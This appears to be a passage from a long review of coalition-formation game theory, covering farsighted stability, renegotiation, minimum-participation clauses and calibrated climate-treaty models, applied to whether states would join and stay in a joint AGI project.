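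The ten states together earn 420, which is 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Ray and Vohra prove that the largest coalition always contains more than half of the states and that, with these costs, the combined payoff is always more than a third of the maximum. There can be at most seven coalitions among 100 states and at most ten among 1,000. If the outcome were much worse than full cooperation, some state would propose a coalition of everyone and the rest would accept.

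These sizes closely resemble the farsighted sizes of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, but the two methods give different results for twelve states. If only one coalition can exist, a state that leaves a coalition of twelve prompts others to leave until eight members remain, and it ends up with 67.5 instead of 72. Under sequential bargaining, the other states that leave can form a second coalition. One state then stays out while three form one coalition and eight form another, and the state outside earns 73.5. A second coalition makes leaving more attractive because outsiders also benefit from what it contributes.

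### Why the smaller group goes first

All ten states would like to be in the pair that stays out, and only the order of moves determines which two are. Those two benefit by ruling themselves out before the large coalition exists, because this leaves eight states, exactly the number that will cooperate without them.

Bloch finds the same pattern among firms that choose how much to produce. Outsiders earn more than members of a cartel, so firms commit one after another to stay out, until one more departure would make the cartel unprofitable. By Bloch's formula, one of ten identical firms stays out and the other nine form the cartel. The outsider earns nine times as much as a member, but each member still earns more than it would with no cartel.

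A commitment to stay out has to be believable. Ray and Vohra give the example of a region that builds polluting factories that would be too costly to replace. For AGI, the closest equivalent might be a state that has spent heavily on its own chips and data centres and could not easily merge them into a joint project. But a state gains from staying out only if the members' work benefits outsiders, so a state that expects the project to leave it weak has no reason to rush to be the first to commit to staying out.

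### When being outside is costly

Suppose the members of the largest coalition keep some technology to themselves, so each state outside it loses a further amount. If that loss is 20, the pair that would have earned 66 each now earns 46 each. Every state earns 50 if all ten sign, so all ten do. The static test would give only eight members, because a ninth state would earn 45.5 by staying out and 41.5 by joining if nobody else moved.

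Raising the loss to 25 reduces the coalition from ten states to nine. If one state stays out, the other nine now hold together, because a second outsider would earn 40.5 and a member of the nine earns 41.5. The first outsider therefore gets 56.5 after the loss. At a loss of 20, the nine would not have held together, and the prospect of a second exit kept the first state in. A state that can count on all the others gains by staying out until the loss reaches 31.5. At that point, the static test gives the same answer as the farsighted one.

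Excluding outsiders from the benefits therefore makes staying out less attractive, but it also makes the remaining members less likely to leave, which benefits the state that stays out first. A joint AGI project that relied on moderate penalties could lose a member by increasing them. It would avoid this problem only if exclusion were so harmful that no state would accept it on any terms.

Dollinger (2024), in *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests*, studies exclusion in a setting closer to a race. Players compete for a prize, and more effort raises a player's chance of winning. Allies pool their efforts and share the prize. Separately, players can form technological partnerships that make effort less burdensome, and larger partnerships do this more. Dollinger looks for stable alliances instead of modelling a sequence of offers. Without technological partnerships, no alliance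 is stable. But if all players share a partnership and can expel from it anyone who leaves the alliance, an alliance of all players can be stable.

The result depends on how costs rise. If each further unit of effort costs more than the last, the threat of expulsion is enough. If every unit costs the same, only the players with the lowest costs put in any effort. Expulsion would raise the other players' costs, but this does not threaten them because they put in no effort. In an AGI project, cutting a state off from shared computing power would likewise deter it only if it needed that power to compete.

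### When membership is worth more as it grows

A project can also become more attractive to its members as others join. Pooled chips, data and researchers may be worth little among three states but a great deal among ten. For example, ten states, A to J, might differ in how many others must join before they benefit from membership.

| State | Others that must be in before it gains |
|---|---|
| A, B | 0 |
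| C, D | 3 |
| E | 4 |
| F | 5 |
| G | 6 |
| H | 7 |
| I, J | 9 |

If the states are myopic, A and B join and no one else does, because C and every other remaining state need at least three members already inside. Coalitions of two and ten both pass the static test. In the coalition of ten, no member would gain by leaving while the other nine stay.

A farsighted C joins anyway. With three members in place, D joins at once, which gives E the four it needs. F, G and H follow in the same way, bringing the project to eight members. States I and J each need nine others, so the chain would stop again if both judged only the immediate result. But state I foresees that its entry would bring in J, so it joins, and the project reaches ten members.

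Only states C and I need to look ahead. C needs to predict only that D will follow its immediate interest, and state I needs to predict only that J will do the same. C also benefits from the later entries, but it doesn't need to predict them to want to join. A chain of entries therefore requires less foresight than the ten-state public-good example, where each new member makes it more tempting for the others to stay out.

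A state that joins early because it expects another to follow still takes a loss at first. C belongs to a project that is too small for it until D joins. Suppose C loses 2 in each round before D joins and gains 1 in each round afterwards. If D joins one round after C, C recovers its loss in two rounds. If D's parliament takes ten rounds to ratify, C loses 20 and needs twenty rounds to recover it. An impatient government might refuse to join first, even if it was sure that D would follow. C and D also have identical needs, so each would prefer the other to go first. A fixed order of moves determines who does, but without one both might wait.

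C could also be wrong about D. If D needed four others instead of three, joining would not benefit it immediately, so it would join only if it, like C, foresaw that its entry would bring in E. This uncertainty is a serious difficulty for a joint AGI project, because governments have reasons to hide how much they need one another's chips and how close they are to succeeding alone.

### Open and exclusive accession

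In an open project, states C and I can start their chains without the members' consent. Under exclusive membership, a single refusal can stop the whole sequence. Suppose the members would never admit D, perhaps because it is a military rival. After C joined, E and every later state would then find too few members to join. Without D, no group larger than A and B could satisfy all of its members. C would foresee this and stay out, so the project would lose eight states by excluding D.

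Exclusive membership also matters in the public-good example once a second coalition can form. The pair would refuse any new member, although the coalition of eight would admit the pair. If one of the eight could join the pair without its consent, and the other seven stayed together, that state's payoff would rise from 36 to 53.5, and the payoff of each original member of the pair would fall from 66 to 53.5. The pair therefore keeps its gain from committing first only as long as it can exclude others.

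In contests with open membership, identical players can all end up in one alliance. Dollinger reports that Yi and Shin found this alliance to be an equilibrium, and that Belleflamme showed it need not be one when players differ. This matters for AGI because a state with most of the advanced chips would contribute much more to an alliance than it would get back.

### Signing together or in turn

If the ten states with different needs had to sign simultaneously, the coalition might not grow beyond two members. All ten would sign if each expected all the others to, but if each expected only A and B to sign, only those two would. When states sign in turn and in public, D can see that C has signed and does not have to guess.

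Ray and Vohra draw a similar contrast with a model by Dixit and Olson, in which people decide independently whether to join a group that will pay for a public good. The good is worth providing only if a minimum number of people join. That game always has one equilibrium in which nobody provides the good and another in which just enough people join. Dixit and Olson concentrate on a third, in which everyone joins with the same probability, and find that large populations then do very badly. Ray and Vohra argue that if the same people made offers in sequence, most would decline and the last few would form a group just large enough to provide the good.

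Sequential signing therefore reduces the risk that every state waits for the others, but it also gives an advantage to the first states to stay out. The first effect matters more when outsiders gain little, because states then benefit from seeing who has already signed. If staying out is very profitable, the order of moves lets some states leave the costs to the rest.

### Minimum-participation clauses

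A treaty can make one state's entry conditional on the entry of others. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force.

Such a clause protects early joiners. If the AGI project took effect only with four members, C could sign at once and lose nothing while it waited for D. C would not need to predict D's decision, so the clause would substitute for foresight. The project would then grow to eight members. The last two, I and J, would join through an accession agreement that took effect only when both had ratified it.

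The clause can also prevent free-riding. Suppose the treaty in the public-good example takes effect only if all ten states ratify. A state that refuses gets 9.5 instead of 50, so every state signs. If the clause requires only eight, each of the eight signatories is still needed, and refusing would reduce its payoff from 34 to 9.5. But the other two states stay out and earn 65.5 each.

States would first have to agree on the minimum. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* therefore models a game in which countries set the minimum before they decide whether to sign. The paper examines why countries that know they will be tempted to free-ride would agree to bind themselves. In the ten-state example, one reason is that they do not yet know who would get to stay out. A minimum of ten gives each state 50, while a minimum of eight gives it 40.3 on average if every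 state is equally likely to be an outsider. A state that felt sure of staying out would vote for eight. In the 2015 paper's model, players vote for the efficient size and a coalition of that size forms. The mechanism was also highly effective in that paper's experiments.

The clause's threat has the same weakness as the assumption that any exit destroys the whole agreement. If the tenth state refused to join, the other nine would do better to sign a new treaty without it, and a state that expected this would refuse. The clause works only if the others would hesitate to start again, for instance because a new round of ratification would take years. It also does not prevent states from leaving once the treaty is in force, unless the treaty lapses when membership falls below the minimum.

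### Do exits and the order of moves decide the result?

The main objection to these models is that their results depend on unrealistic assumptions. Bloch's game assumes that a coalition can never lose a member and that states speak in a fixed order, but real treaties usually let members withdraw, and real negotiations have no official speaking order. *Does the grand coalition form?* objects that the predictions are sensitive to the bargaining procedure, which is rarely observable. Bloch acknowledged that both features drive the result and called for models without them.

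When states are identical, the order matters less because it determines only which states join which coalition, not how large the coalitions are. Ray and Vohra add that any bargaining procedure in which members divide their gains equally would produce the same sizes. In their own model, bargaining leads members to share almost equally when they lose little from delay.

Other procedures can produce different outcomes. Montero compares Ray and Vohra's fixed order with a procedure that draws each proposer at random. The random draw tends to give the proposer a large advantage, while the fixed order tends to favour those who respond. Neither is always more efficient. Which one better describes talks on an AGI project would depend on whether a state that rejected a draft could propose its own.

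When states are unequal, the process may have no equilibrium. In one of Bloch's examples, A most wants to work with B, B with C, and C with A. If players follow rules that depend only on the current offer and the coalitions already formed, someone always prefers to wait for a better partner, so no outcome is an equilibrium. Changing the order of moves does not help, since the three players are in the same position. Bloch notes that the problem would disappear if the players could bargain freely over how to share the gains, since a willing partner could then offer a larger share to a reluctant one.

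The ban on exits also matters less in the ten-state example than the objection implies. If one of the eight could leave after the pair had formed, it would earn 53.5 instead of 36, provided nobody followed. But the remaining seven would shrink to five, just as they do when outsiders act separately, and the leaver would end up with 31.5, so a member that foresees this would stay even if it were free to leave.

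The eight do need the pair to commit to staying out. Otherwise, a member of the eight could leave in the hope that an outsider would take its place, which is the weakness in the farsighted argument for a coalition of eight. The commitment makes free-riding profitable for the pair, but it also makes cooperation safer for the eight, because no outsider can replace a member that leaves.

Ray and Vohra defend the assumption more directly by pointing to actions that are too expensive to undo. Where a commitment can be undone, they accept that states would renegotiate. The eight could offer each member of the pair 74 to join a coalition of all ten and still keep 44 each, so everyone would gain by 8. But this offer makes sense only after the pair has stood apart, because until then all ten are in the same position and cannot all receive 74 for giving up a place outside. Ray and Vohra therefore argue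 that the smaller group has to form first, even if it later joins the rest, and that the final division will still favour it.

Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They apply the recursion to a model of the world economy and the climate, and show that the resulting treaties survive when countries can renegotiate their membership. The method still works when countries differ in wealth, productivity and fossil-fuel reserves, because these differences add a separate amount to each country's payoff without changing its incentive to join. That is very unlikely to hold for AGI, because a state's chips and researchers would affect both what it could contribute to a joint project and how well it could do alone.

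## Renegotiation over time: patience, delay and lasting agreements

Governments can usually reopen an agreement after it has begun. This makes bargaining hard to analyse because, as Vartiainen (2011) explains, there is no final step that settles the payoffs, and so no point from which to reason backwards. Bloch's model avoids the problem by making coalitions permanent, and indirect dominance avoids it by ignoring what states earn along the way. But if each move takes a year or more, a state may care a great deal about what it earns in the meantime.

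Konishi and Ray (2003) model coalition formation as a process that need never end. At each date some arrangement is in force, and a group of states may replace it with another if it has the power to do so. The process specifies the probability of each move. A state values an arrangement by everything it expects to earn from then on, with later payoffs reduced by the discount factor. It agrees to a move only if that value rises, and its expectations about later moves must be correct. Konishi and Ray link deterministic processes with one possible final arrangement to the core, and those with several to Chwe's largest consistent set. They also study processes that cycle.

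### How patient a member must be

Adding time to the ten-state example shows how much patience the farsighted argument needs. In the coalition of eight, each member earns 34 per round. Suppose that one leaves and that another follows in each of the next two rounds. The first leaver gets 51.5, then 39.5, then 29.5 for good. Compared with staying, it gains 17.5 and 5.5 and then loses 4.5 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, it stays if

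17.5 + 5.5δ ≤ 4.5δ²/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least about 0.853. Below that, the state leaves even though it knows exactly what will follow.

How patient a government must be to stay depends on how quickly the others react. If the exits come a year apart, it stays as long as it discounts future payoffs at less than about 17 per cent a year. If they come five years apart, the limit drops to about 3 per cent. A government that expected AGI to arrive before the others could react would have even less reason to stay.

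A treaty could remove the early gain by making all withdrawals take effect on the same date. The leaver would then go straight from 34 to 29.5, so it would stay however impatient it was. But the others would need time to respond to a notice of withdrawal, or each state that wanted to leave would give notice on the last possible day.

More patience does not always support a larger coalition. If one state leaves per round and nobody rejoins, the largest coalition that lasts in the ten-state example is as follows.

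| Discount factor | Largest lasting coalition |
|---|---|
| 0.853 or more | 8 |
| 0.800 to 0.853 | 9 |
| 0.794 to 0.800 | 10 |
| 0.667 to 0.794 | 5 |
| 0.635 to 0.667 | 6 |
| below 0.635 | 3 |

When states are very patient, a member of a coalition of nine can leave and rely on the other eight to stay together. At a discount factor of 0.82, the eight would break up too. The leaver would get 65.5, 51.5 and 39.5 in the first three periods and 29.5 in every period after that, which is worth less to it than the 41.5 per period it would get by staying. The ranges of discount factors for nine and ten are too narrow to base plans on, but they show that a smaller coalition's stability can undermine a larger one.

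### Agreements inside agreements

These calculations allow only exits. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Jobst Heitzig uses Konishi and Ray's framework to study states that can keep signing and cancelling agreements indefinitely. Agreements can also be nested, so a coalition can join a wider agreement as a single party while its own stays in force. Heitzig's main example is linked carbon markets, in which two regional blocs might later join a global market.

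Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it. Cancelling an agreement also cancels every wider agreement built on it, because one of the parties to the wider agreement no longer exists. Heitzig considers two rules for cancellation. Under the unanimous rule, everyone in the outermost affected agreement must consent to the cancellation. Under the unilateral rule, any one member of an agreement can cancel it.

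The members of a new agreement divide the surplus it creates compared with a situation where only that agreement is missing. The order of signing therefore affects how much each state gets. Take three states with the same payoff formula as in the ten-state example. Each earns 2.5 if none cooperate. If A and B sign an agreement, they earn 3 each and C earns 4.5. Full cooperation yields 13.5 in total, so each state gets 4.5 if all three sign at once and share equally. But if A and B sign first, the total is already 10.5, and the wider agreement adds only 3. Each state gets 1 of that, so A and B end up with 4 each and C with 5.5.

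The same rule rewards latecomers in the ten-state example. If eight states sign first and all ten then sign a wider agreement, the total rises from 403 to 500. Each state gains 9.7, so the eight have 43.7 each and the two latecomers have 75.2 each. States that first stand apart also end up with more in Ray and Vohra's bargaining.

A state consents to a move only if it expects the move to leave it at least as well off as continued talks would. A move also fails if some of the states that must consent to it all prefer a different move they could make by themselves. Any state whose consent is needed can insist on leaving things as they are. Heitzig shows that a simple negotiation would produce this behaviour. One state makes a proposal, others may suggest substitutes, and the surviving proposal takes effect only if every state whose consent it needs agrees. If it fails, the talks restart after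 a very short delay.

### Why a grand coalition lasts once it has formed

Heitzig separates the question of whether a grand coalition lasts once states have reached it (persistence) from whether they reach it at all (arrival). The paper proves persistence for every discount factor and under both cancellation rules.

Under the unanimous rule, the grand coalition would break up only if every state expected to gain from the breakup. But full cooperation gives the highest possible total payoff, so they cannot all gain.

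The argument for the unilateral rule is different. A member would not cancel the overall agreement, because that would restore the previous arrangement, and it signed because it preferred the agreement to that arrangement. Nor would it cancel a narrower agreement inside the overall one, which would end both. It could have cancelled the narrower agreement one step earlier, and if it had preferred the result, it would not have signed the overall agreement.

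This seems to contradict the ten-state example, in which one state and then another leave the grand coalition. But in Heitzig's model, a member can only cancel an agreement for everyone, not withdraw while the rest carry on. The paper defends this unilateral rule by pointing to the withdrawal clause in the Paris Agreement. When the United States withdrew, however, the other members kept the agreement, a case Heitzig does not analyse.

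The omission matters a great deal. Suppose one state leaves the grand coalition of ten and the other nine stay together for the time being. The leaver earns 81.5 and each of the others earns 41.5. If all ten then sign a new overall agreement under the same sharing rule, each gains 4.5, so the leaver gets 86 and the other nine get 46 each. Any member could therefore try to improve on its original 50 by leaving and coming back. The proof of persistence does not rule this out, and members of a joint AGI project could probably do the same unless the project's rules prevented it.

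### Whether it forms at all

Heitzig also proves that the process can stop only at a grand coalition, except in cases that depend on exact ties. If states never reach a grand coalition, they must keep signing and cancelling smaller agreements forever.

Arrival is certain under the following conditions:

- States are impatient enough, and every agreement raises the combined payoff of its signatories. They then never cancel anything, and a grand coalition of ten forms after at most nine agreements.
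- There are only three states. The only way to undo a pair is for at least one of its members to cancel the agreement, and that state cannot gain both by signing and by cancelling.
- Every state prefers even its worst version of the grand coalition to its best outcome without one. The full proof of this result covers only the unanimous rule.

The last condition fails in the ten-state example, because a state outside a coalition of nine earns 81.5, compared with 50 if all sign at once. So if the ten states are patient, these results do not guarantee that they will ever cooperate fully.

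That does not mean they would fail. Heitzig used an earlier definition of a worthwhile move to search for endless cycles in two four-player economic models, one of a public good and the other of competing firms. The search covered several hundred sets of parameter values for each model, and every equilibrium it found ended in a grand coalition. In one case, an inefficient firm would earn 4.31 if all four firms signed at once but 4.97 if it joined after the other three, so it free-rode at first, which delayed full cooperation but did not prevent it.

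Heitzig did construct one endless cycle under the earlier definition. Two pairs of players compete for the same income. A and B sign an agreement and capture the income, then C and D sign their own and take it from them. A and B then cancel their agreement, C and D cancel theirs, and the cycle restarts. Together the four players average 180 per round, though they could have 256 in a grand coalition. They never form one because it would divide the gains according to their current positions, and at every stage one of the pairs expects more from the next step in the cycle.

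The current definition rules this cycle out because a state's prospects must fall at some point in any cycle, and the state would insist on staying put there. Heitzig therefore proves that no cycle can follow a fixed schedule. States might still cycle at random. The paper neither finds such a case nor rules it out, so whether arrival can fail remains open.

### Why patience makes arrival harder to guarantee

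One more round without full cooperation lowers patient states' payoffs very little. In the ten-state example, the coalition of eight produces 97 less per round than the grand coalition. If states discount the future at 5 per cent a year, a year's delay lowers the combined payoff by about 4.7, averaged over all future rounds with the same discounting. A day's delay lowers it by only about 0.013. But a state that joins last still gets 75.2 instead of 50, so holding out for a better deal becomes more attractive.

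Fast negotiation has the same effect as patience, because the discount factor depends on the length of a round as well as on impatience. If governments let software agents negotiate for them, a round might last seconds instead of years, and the discount factor would be very close to 1. When the discount factor is that high, delay does little harm if the states eventually agree, but it also puts no pressure on them to agree.

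The case Heitzig considers most realistic is still unresolved. In this case, any member can cancel an agreement, states are very patient, and they divide each round's gains as they arrive. Heitzig suggests dividing an agreement's long-run gains instead. If states do this and every agreement leaves its signatories jointly no worse off in the long run, no state gains by cancelling, and the grand coalition forms at any discount factor, even under the unilateral rule.

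Heitzig also recommends requiring everyone's consent to cancel an agreement where possible, for example by having software agents place deposits that they forfeit if they leave. But the model contains no mistakes, secrets or changes in circumstances, so a state never regrets an agreement that it cannot leave. In an AGI project, a member might discover after signing that the system was unsafe or that another member had concealed its progress, and would then have good reason to want to leave.

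### Payments without limit

Heitzig's results on arrival also rely on states being able to pay one another any amount. In the grand coalition of the ten-state example, each state earns 50 before payments. To give the two latecomers 75.2 each, the other eight would together have to pay each of them 25.2 per round, about half of what a state earns from full cooperation, for as long as the agreement lasted. If the eight could not pay enough to match the 65.5 that each outsider already earned, the outsiders would refuse to join and the process could stop at eight members.

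Heitzig accepts this limit and notes that persistence would still hold under it. A cap on payments might even help in some cases, because it would also restrict the smaller groups that block a grand coalition to capture a large share. In a joint AGI project, members could pay with money, computing power or access to models, but a state that feared losing a military lead might not accept any of these as compensation.

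Full cooperation is also less certain if states cannot undo their actions. In *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998), renegotiation always produces the grand coalition if players can keep negotiating after carrying out an agreement, but it may not if they must then leave the game. States can renegotiate who pays for a data centre or who may use a model, but they cannot take back a discovery that a rival has copied, and they may be unable to recall a powerful system after releasing it.

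### Suspending the talks

Renegotiation can also enlarge a coalition before anyone has signed. In *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019), states can suspend the talks when too few have joined. In each round, states decide whether to join, and those that join decide whether to sign a permanent agreement, which any one of them can veto. If they do not sign, all states act alone for a round and the talks start again.

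The simplest version resembles the treaty in which a cut in pollution costs a member 4.4 and is worth 1 to every state. Suppose nine states are due to sign, which would give each of them 4.6 per round, but one stays out. The other eight could sign without it and get 3.6 each per round permanently. If they wait, they get nothing for one round and then 4.6 each per round once the ninth has joined. With a discount factor of 0.8, waiting is worth an average of 3.68 per round, so they wait. Because they would wait, the ninth state gains nothing by holding out and joins at once.

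More generally, if a cut costs a member c and is worth b to each state, an agreement of k states can hold when

c/b ≤ k < c/b + 1/(1 − δ)

The static test allows only the smallest k in this range. As δ approaches 1, the upper limit rises to the total number of states. This version assumes that the same states will be asked to join in the next round.

Kováč and Schmidt also analyse the ten-state example with a lottery in each round to decide who should join. With a discount factor of 0.6, agreements of six, seven or eight states can form. Suppose the lottery picks eight states and one of them stays out. The remaining seven could sign and earn 27.5 each. If they wait, they earn 9.5 for one round and then enter a new lottery, in which each has an 80 per cent chance of becoming a member and earning 34, and a 20 per cent chance of being an outsider and earning 65.5. Waiting is worth just under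 28 per round on average, which is more than they would earn by signing, so they wait.

Applying the same conditions to all ten states gives a more hopeful result than the farsighted models did. If nine states sign without the tenth, they earn 41.5 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a round for the tenth is worth 45.95 to each of them, so they wait and the tenth joins. Patience helps here because it makes the states that have joined more willing to wait for the last one. The grand coalition can form whenever the discount factor is above about 0.79, and above about 0.89 it is the only coalition that would sign.

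This depends on what states expect. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever signs. If everyone knows in advance which states would make up a coalition of any given size, agreements of any size from two to ten states can form at a discount factor of 0.8. States will accept a small agreement now if they expect another small one in the next round, but will refuse it if they expect a large one.

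The agreement also has to last after states sign it. Kováč and Schmidt argue that members would not dissolve it even if they could, provided that the same states would then be asked to form it again. But their argument does not cover a single state leaving while the others carry on, and Heitzig's model has the same gap.

For a joint AGI project, the main difficulty is what happens during the delay. In the ten-state example, each state earns 9.5 in a round without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.8, the nine would stop waiting if that figure fell below 7.5. A race that continued while talks were suspended could easily push it below 7.5, especially if the state holding out was using the time to get ahead. The threat to suspend talks would be more believable if the states could first agree to pause the most dangerous work.

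### Short agreements and exposed investments

States could also sign a short agreement when talks on a long one fail. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) shows how this can encourage more of them to take part. In its model, countries pollute and invest in green technology. Most countries prefer to free-ride if a treaty can specify both, but participation can be much higher if it cannot specify investment.

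The reason is a hold-up problem. A country that has invested in clean technology can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more when they next negotiate. Expecting this, it invests less. A long agreement avoids the problem by postponing the next negotiation, but only a large coalition is willing to commit to one. If a country stays out, the remaining members may therefore sign only a short agreement and invest less, which also hurts the country outside. Under some conditions, this threat is enough to produce full cooperation at the best possible level.

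Investment in AGI could be exposed in a similar way. A state that built large data centres for a joint project might have to contribute more computing power at the next renewal. A long agreement that fixed contributions in advance would protect it, but the founders could offer one only if enough states joined. The effect depends on investments taking longer to pay off than a short agreement lasts, and it would be weak if members could rent computing power at short notice. A long agreement might also become outdated quickly, because AI changes much faster than energy systems.

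Small differences in the rules can change the result. In Kováč and Schmidt's model, larger coalitions can form without any investment, while in Battaglini and Harstad's they cannot. Kováč and Schmidt attribute the difference to the rule for states that join the talks but fail to sign a long agreement. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, those states must stay in the coalition and negotiate a short agreement. Without investment, a state can then block the long agreement and benefit from the short ones, so large long-term agreements do not form. Kováč and Schmidt let states withdraw at that point. In the ten-state example, the short agreement then shrinks to three members, which makes blocking the long one less attractive.

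### Membership that grows or shrinks

The environment and the technology also change while states negotiate. In *Dynamic effects on the stability of international environmental agreements*, de Zeeuw (2008) added gradual changes in emissions and found that small and large farsighted coalitions both remained possible only if the costs of emissions were fairly unimportant compared with the costs of reducing them. Large farsighted coalitions can therefore disappear when the problem is serious, which is when cooperation would be worth most. One possible reason is that if members adjust slowly after an exit, the leaver enjoys its early gains for longer. If each step of the reaction took two rounds instead of one, the required discount factor would rise from 0.853 to about 0.923.

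Membership may also change because the benefits of joining change. Wagener and de Zeeuw (2011), in *The Size of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, study five countries, or blocs of countries, that share the cost of developing clean technology if they join a treaty. Without this cost, the stable coalition in their model has only two members. If the technology is expensive and effective, a coalition can grow from three members when pollution is high to all five as pollution falls. A coalition of all five can also shrink to two as pollution rises, if the technology is cheap and ineffective.

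The expensive technology is the closer parallel to AGI, since the cost of development gives states a strong reason to share it. But the countries in this model reapply the static test at each renegotiation and do not foresee that membership will change. A farsighted state might stay out of the coalition of three if it expected the others to reduce pollution anyway.

An agreement's long-run size can also depend on its starting conditions. In *Dynamic Models for International Environmental Agreements* (Breton, Sbragia and Zaccour, 2008), members can punish outsiders at some loss to themselves. Depending on the circumstances, the long-run result is full membership, partial membership or no stable agreement. When more than one result is possible, the initial number of members and the initial pollution level determine which one occurs. A joint AGI project might likewise need a minimum number of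 founders before it could grow.

Founders could also attract more members by asking less of them. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that when signatories cooperate only partially, a coalition that starts small can become large over time. It also finds that broad agreements that demand little and soon expire leave some countries better off, and none worse off, than narrow agreements that demand a lot and last a long time.

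A variation on the ten-state example shows why a less demanding agreement can last. Suppose that each member gives its partners' benefits only two-ninths of the weight it gives its own. In a coalition of all ten, each then contributes 3 instead of 10 and earns 25.5. A state that left would also earn 25.5 if the other nine stayed, so the grand coalition just passes the static test, without any need for foresight or patience. Every state does better than in the coalition of three whose members give full weight to each other's benefits, where no state earns more than 15.5. But the ten states secure only about 40 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 76 per cent for the farsighted coalition of eight. For AGI, such an agreement might cover shared safety testing and leave each state free to develop its own systems. It would be easier to sustain than a joint project but would do less to slow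 a race.

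## Simulations with calibrated climate models

Most of the results so far come from models with identical states and payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Economists can instead estimate payoffs for differing regions with an integrated assessment model, which links each region's economic output to its emissions, emissions to temperature, and temperature to economic damage. They calibrate the model by choosing parameters that fit data on output and emissions, along with published estimates of clean-up costs and climate damage. They can then calculate each region's payoff under every possible coalition and test which coalitions are stable.

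Calibration shows how differences between states affect who would join. One region may be able to cut emissions cheaply but expect little damage from warming, while another faces high costs and heavy damage. But researchers still have to assume how governments would react if a member left, because the data do not show this. Studies with similar data can therefore reach very different conclusions.

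### The static test with unequal regions

*The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues, 2015) applied the static test to five calibrated models that divide the world into six to thirteen regions. Without payments between members, no stable coalition had more than three regions. The paper then looked for coalitions that payments could hold together, meaning those whose combined payoff is large enough to give every member at least what it would earn by leaving while the rest stayed.

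| Model | Regions | Largest stable coalition without payments | Largest that payments could hold together | Highest share of the possible gain with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 11 | 3 | 6 | 47% |
| STACO | 12 | 2 | 9 | 68% |
| CWS | 6 | 2 | 6 (all) | 100% |
| WITCH (seven coalitions tested) | 13 | 2 | 4 | 38% |
| RICE | 6 | none | 2 | 11% |

Payments can help when regions differ, because a region that expects heavy damage can pay one that can cut emissions cheaply, and both gain. But the payments have to match each region's incentive to leave. When Lessmann and colleagues tried common rules for sharing emission permits, such as equal permits per person, most of the rules reduced the number of stable coalitions. Money often went from regions that needed persuading to regions that would have stayed anyway.

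The results also depend on how a model divides the world. In CWS, a coalition of two secures 77 per cent of the possible gain without payments. One of the two is a "rest of the world" region containing every country outside the United States, Japan, the European Union, China and the former Soviet Union. The model therefore assumes that many countries already act as one. A model of a joint AGI project that treated the European Union as a single state would make the same kind of assumption.

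*The Incentives to Participate in and the Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, an OECD working paper, uses WITCH to study broader agreements. It finds that, with the right payments, every country could be better off in a grand coalition than with no cooperation. But the coalition would still be unstable, because the total gain is too small to give every country as much as it could get by free-riding. The ten-state example has the same problem. Each state could earn 81.5 by leaving, so matching that for all ten would take 815, but the grand coalition produces only 500.

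### Following the exits from the Kyoto Protocol

Eyckmans (2001), in *On the farsighted stability of the Kyoto Protocol*, applied the static test and a farsighted test to the same payoffs, which isolates the effect of foresight. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Eyckmans represented these countries as four regions in an adapted version of RICE, with China and the rest of the world outside the agreement. Each region's payoff is the present value of its consumption over the whole period, in billions of 1990 dollars.

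| Region | All four stay | It leaves and the others stay | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 111,469 | 111,483 | 111,398 |
| Japan | 61,341 | 61,345 | 61,277 |
| European Union | 147,034 | 146,968 | 146,852 |
| Former Soviet Union | 34,896 | 34,992 | 34,966 |

By the static test, every region except the European Union would leave. The farsighted test adapts Chwe's definition and follows the exits one at a time. If the United States left, the former Soviet Union would gain by leaving too. Only Japan and the European Union would then remain, and Japan would gain slightly by leaving, which would end the agreement. The United States would have lost 71 billion dollars instead of gaining 14 billion, so it stays if it looks ahead. Japan's exit would also set off a collapse, so Japan stays too.

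The former Soviet Union leaves anyway. The agreement assigns it a large share of the emissions cuts because it can make them cheaply, but it expects little benefit from slower warming. It would be better off with no agreement, so the threat of collapse does not deter it. Once it leaves, the United States gains by leaving too, even though Japan then follows and the agreement ends. Foresight reduces the number of regions with a reason to leave the original agreement from three to one, but the agreement still collapses.

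The result changes if members can trade emission permits. Japan and the European Union then pay the United States and the former Soviet Union to cut emissions for them. The former Soviet Union now prefers to stay, but Japan has to pay so much that it leaves. The other three form a coalition that passes the farsighted test. The European Union would gain 51 billion dollars by leaving if the other two stayed together. But the former Soviet Union would then leave too, and the European Union would end up 15 billion dollars worse off than if it had stayed.

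That 15 billion is only about 0.01 per cent of the European Union's payoff, and Eyckmans warns that uncertainty about costs and damages seriously affects the conclusions. He also raised the damage estimates and lowered the discount rates for the four regions, so that the Kyoto targets would match what those regions would jointly choose. He therefore assumes that the Kyoto treaty was worth its total cost, and tests whether its members would stay in it.

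### Sixteen regions and an assumption about free-riding

Osmani and Tol (2009), in *From D’Aspremont to Farsightedly Stable International Environmental Agreements*, used more detailed data. They took estimates for 16 world regions in 2005 from FUND, another integrated assessment model, and simplified them to the same kind of payoff as in the ten-state example:

payoff of region i = bᵢ × (total emission cuts) − (cost of its own cuts)

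A region's cost still rises with the square of its own cut, but the costs and the benefit bᵢ now differ between regions. Each tonne of carbon that any region cuts is worth $4.36 to China and $0.05 to the Middle East. It costs Japan and South Korea, which form one region, $1.42, because FUND estimates that they would benefit from some warming.

The sixteen regions could form 65,519 different coalitions of two or more. Osmani reports that only 56 of these are profitable for all their members, and that 28 of the 56 are farsightedly stable by the study's definition. The largest of the 28 consists of the United States, China, South America, Southeast Asia, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. A second coalition of Canada, Eastern Europe, Central America, South Asia and the small island states can exist alongside it. Together the two cover 11 of the 16 regions.

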